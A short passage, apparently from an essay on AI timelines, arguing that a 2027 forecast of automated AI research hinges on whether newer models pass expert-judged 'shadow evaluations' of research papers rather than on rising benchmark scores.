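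The forecast of faster change also doesn't really depend on machines having uneven abilities, since AI that replaces a whole research staff can't have large gaps in the abilities that research needs. The "superhuman AI researcher" is a demanding human reference point for one kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run the next shadow evaluations on newer models, and if those models produce papers that experts accept, the case for 2027 will be much stronger. Rising scores on checkable tests alone wouldn't reduce the main disagreement.
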